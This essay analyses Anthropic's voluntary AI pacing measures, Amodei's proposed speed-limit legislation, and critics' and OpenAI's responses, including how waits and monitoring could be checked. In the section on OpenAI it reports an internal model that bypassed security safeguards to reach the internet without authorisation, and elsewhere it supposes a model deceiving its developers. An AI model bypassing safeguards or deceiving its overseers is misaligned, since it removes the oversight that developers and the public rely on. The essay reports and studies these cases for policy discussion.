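METR sent six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can make them remove some sensitive findings. Under the terms of METR's October assessment, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. If the same terms apply now and METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, the public would probably hear about it, though perhaps without the evidence.

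### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* combined proposals for legislation with a list of things Anthropic was already doing or about to do. Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives one of the fullest summaries of that list. The table lists the measures that slow something down or move people.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
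| Later pretraining | The first stage of training the next frontier model, from November until at least January | Sales of current models, and research for future ones | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model, and all work with older ones | 14 days pass after training |
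| Paused releases | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests |
| Delayed internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | Limited use during testing | Anthropic strengthens its monitoring and controls |
| Staff moves | Capability work by dozens of technical staff, with over 100 more on the way | Capability work by everyone else | No date for the first group, who moved indefinitely |

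Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. METR can check, but it has no power to make Anthropic wait longer.

Anthropic has postponed training a model that doesn't exist yet and has separately held back the release of other models. Some news reports conflated these measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a pause in releasing the latest model, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in releasing the next one.

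Amodei said that no incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay doesn't affect the models that customers already use (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

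The delay may do much less to slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. His estimate is small because research continues during the delay. If Anthropic's researchers find a better training method in December, they can use it in January, and the model will be better than the one they would have started in November. A delay like this can therefore reduce a company's sales without slowing AI development much.

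Restricting a model inside the company is more relevant to RSI because the model would do AI research there. Amodei wrote in the past tense that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model", so this restriction may already be over.

The staff moves could also slow research, perhaps out of proportion to the number of people moving. Claude already writes most of the code, so the people Anthropic lacks are those who can judge which experiments should get the scarce chips. According to Parekh, several of its most senior capability leads are moving to safety work. Anthropic would have trouble replacing their judgement with more copies of Claude.

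Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Good security doesn't slow Anthropic's research, but without it, someone could steal a model and use it for AI research without observing any waiting period.

### How much would a 14-day wait slow things down?

Suppose Anthropic takes 120 days to build each generation of models, and the wait adds its full 14 days. A new generation then arrives every 134 days, so progress is about 10% slower. If automated research cut the building time to 14 days, the same wait would double the time per generation and halve the pace. In general, if *g* is the number of days it takes to build a generation and *w* is the wait:

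slowdown = w / (g + w)

The table compares Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation.

| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 60 days | 19% slower | 50% slower | 60% slower |
| 14 days | 50% slower | 81% slower | 87% slower |

The real effect would be smaller, because these figures assume that all research stops during the wait. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it two and a half times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take 11.2 days with the new one. They lose 2.8 days, which slows progress in the 120-day case by only about 2%.

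Researchers lose more time when the new model is a big improvement. If it made research ten times as fast, they would lose 11.2 of the 14 days. So the wait delays them little while models improve gradually, but much more if research starts to accelerate out of control, which is when people would most need the time.

Lifland's model takes some of this into account. He estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. By his reckoning, the 14-day wait would achieve more than the six-week training delay, despite being shorter, because it restricts the research itself.

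### Could anyone check the wait?

Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for research "aimed at" improving the capabilities of future ones, so an evaluator would need to know what the researchers were trying to do, which will sometimes be unclear. For example, Anthropic might ask a new model to look for security holes in the code that trains Claude. That is allowed, but if the model also finds a bug that was wasting a tenth of the chips, the next Claude will probably be more capable.

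*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which predates Amodei's essay, proposes a rule that would be easier to check. A company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For a fixed number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90, the company could use that model only for safety testing. The auditor would mostly need to compare fingerprints and dates, and wouldn't have to guess at anyone's purpose.

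The company could keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule stopped training too, annawang argues, companies would submit fewer versions for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the wait, and progress would jump when the wait ended. Someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough to fall under the rule, and Anthropic makes that decision in its own voluntary version.

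### The speed limits Amodei wants in law

Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every company at or near the frontier, and to let a qualified government agency make it much longer. During that time, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. He presents this as a way to prevent full RSI, which he thinks would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company".

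The wait would set a minimum time between generations. In the earlier made-up example, where each generation cut the time to the next by a third, an unlimited number of generations would fit into three years. With a 90-day wait between generations, only three would fit, and with a 14-day wait, six would. This assumes that companies can build each generation only with the help of the one before. But it shows why even a short wait matters if AI research becomes very fast, since a more capable model couldn't shorten it.

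A 90-day wait would not by itself forbid full RSI. After the wait, a company could let the model build its successor with no human involvement, then wait another 90 days and let the successor do the same. People would have time to examine each model, but the wait alone wouldn't require anyone to understand it.

The rest of Amodei's framework is supposed to close this gap. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. The government could also block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. With these powers, an agency could use the 90 days to stop a dangerous model from ever working on its successor.

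Amodei also wants limits on the frontier as a whole. One option is to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Another is to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for building safer technology. According to Johnson, Amodei also suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

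Westover (2026) argues against this kind of rule in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. He argues that auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements, under great pressure to let companies continue, and that the companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". He also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge.

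Westover is right that thresholds are hard to apply. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI research by mid-July, nearly four months before the company said it had. A cap on computing power would be easier to measure and would work even if nobody could assess the models, but it would give companies less reason to make their models safe. A fixed wait is a reasonable compromise because it slows everyone down a little without requiring proof that a model is dangerous.

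These proposals go well beyond the draft bill that leaked in October, which left out pacing and would have overridden many state laws. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agrees with Amodei on this and on keeping AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

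### Critics who want Anthropic to do more

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If Anthropic builds six more generations of AI before losing the ability to stop it, and no progress happens during the waits, he calculates that the promise would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, and writes, "You need to stop the car!"

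Häggström's sum favors Anthropic in one way, because it ignores the research that would continue during the waits. Lifland's estimates of two to four weeks are probably more realistic. But the sum also leaves out what people might learn while waiting. If two weeks of testing revealed that a model was deceiving its developers, and they then refused to let it do research, the wait would have gained much more than two weeks.

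Häggström makes a stronger point when he asks why Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait that Amodei recommends. If 60 to 90 days is a sensible legal minimum, 14 days is presumably too short for safety. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day wait over time. The obvious reason for the gap is that a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind, which is also the reason Anthropic gives for not pausing alone.

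Lifland, by contrast, calls the wait promising. His main disagreement with Amodei is about its purpose. Amodei writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks a few extra weeks are useful mostly as practice.

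Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the measures. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run its race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races. He considers even the standards at Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate".

### Critics who call slowing down harmful or self-serving

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours of its publication, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. He has a financial interest, since a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, but he could still be right.

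*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) makes a fuller case against slowing down. It appeared on the same day as Amodei's November essay but is about pausing AI in general. It argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep funding it, and that they are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest dry up, and humanity might never build superintelligence. The post considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

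This is a weak objection to what Anthropic has done. Investors seemed unworried by a six-week delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, after falling below their offer price the week before. The shares may have risen for other reasons, as Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The objection is stronger against the long international pause that Lifland wants.

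The rise in the share price lends some support to the suspicion that pacing suits Anthropic. Karpf pointed out in September that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down while his company was winning. A delay imposed on every company would preserve much of that lead, but the measures Anthropic adopted in November bind only Anthropic, so rivals can use the time to catch up. The suspicion therefore fits the proposed legislation better than the voluntary measures.

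### OpenAI's response

Later on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits, which would change over time, on how intelligent superintelligence may become. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI therefore postponed training for safety reasons before Anthropic did, though Amodei says no incident forced Anthropic's delay.

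OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested a more exact way to set such limits. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and no company would cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own record of loss. But he warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning improves a model's coding, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at AI research. A law could combine OpenAI's approach, which would limit how capable models become, with Amodei's wait, which limits how soon a company can use them to build more.

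### What the measures leave unanswered

No published evidence shows that *The MisAnthropic Statement* caused any of this. Nolan mentions the statement and the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, but quotes nothing from Amodei about the statement. He writes that Amodei proposed the waiting period to address some of the concerns about RSI. Anthropic had begun moving staff months earlier. It also had other reasons to act in November, when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and the company determined that it had met its own threshold for AI research.

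The measures partly address the charge that Anthropic "races". For the first 14 days, the company will not use its best new model for research that would make the next one more capable, a restriction it did not impose when it held back products in the past. January will be a better test, because if Anthropic finds its safeguards inadequate and extends the training delay while OpenAI goes ahead, it will be hard to say that Anthropic puts speed first.

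Anthropic has not given up the goal of having AI build better AI. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which leaves the company free to pursue it with oversight. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The measures also do almost nothing about the concentration of power. Anthropic chose the length of the wait, decides which models it covers and can end the experiment at any time. Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency overrule the company, but Congress would have to pass it first.
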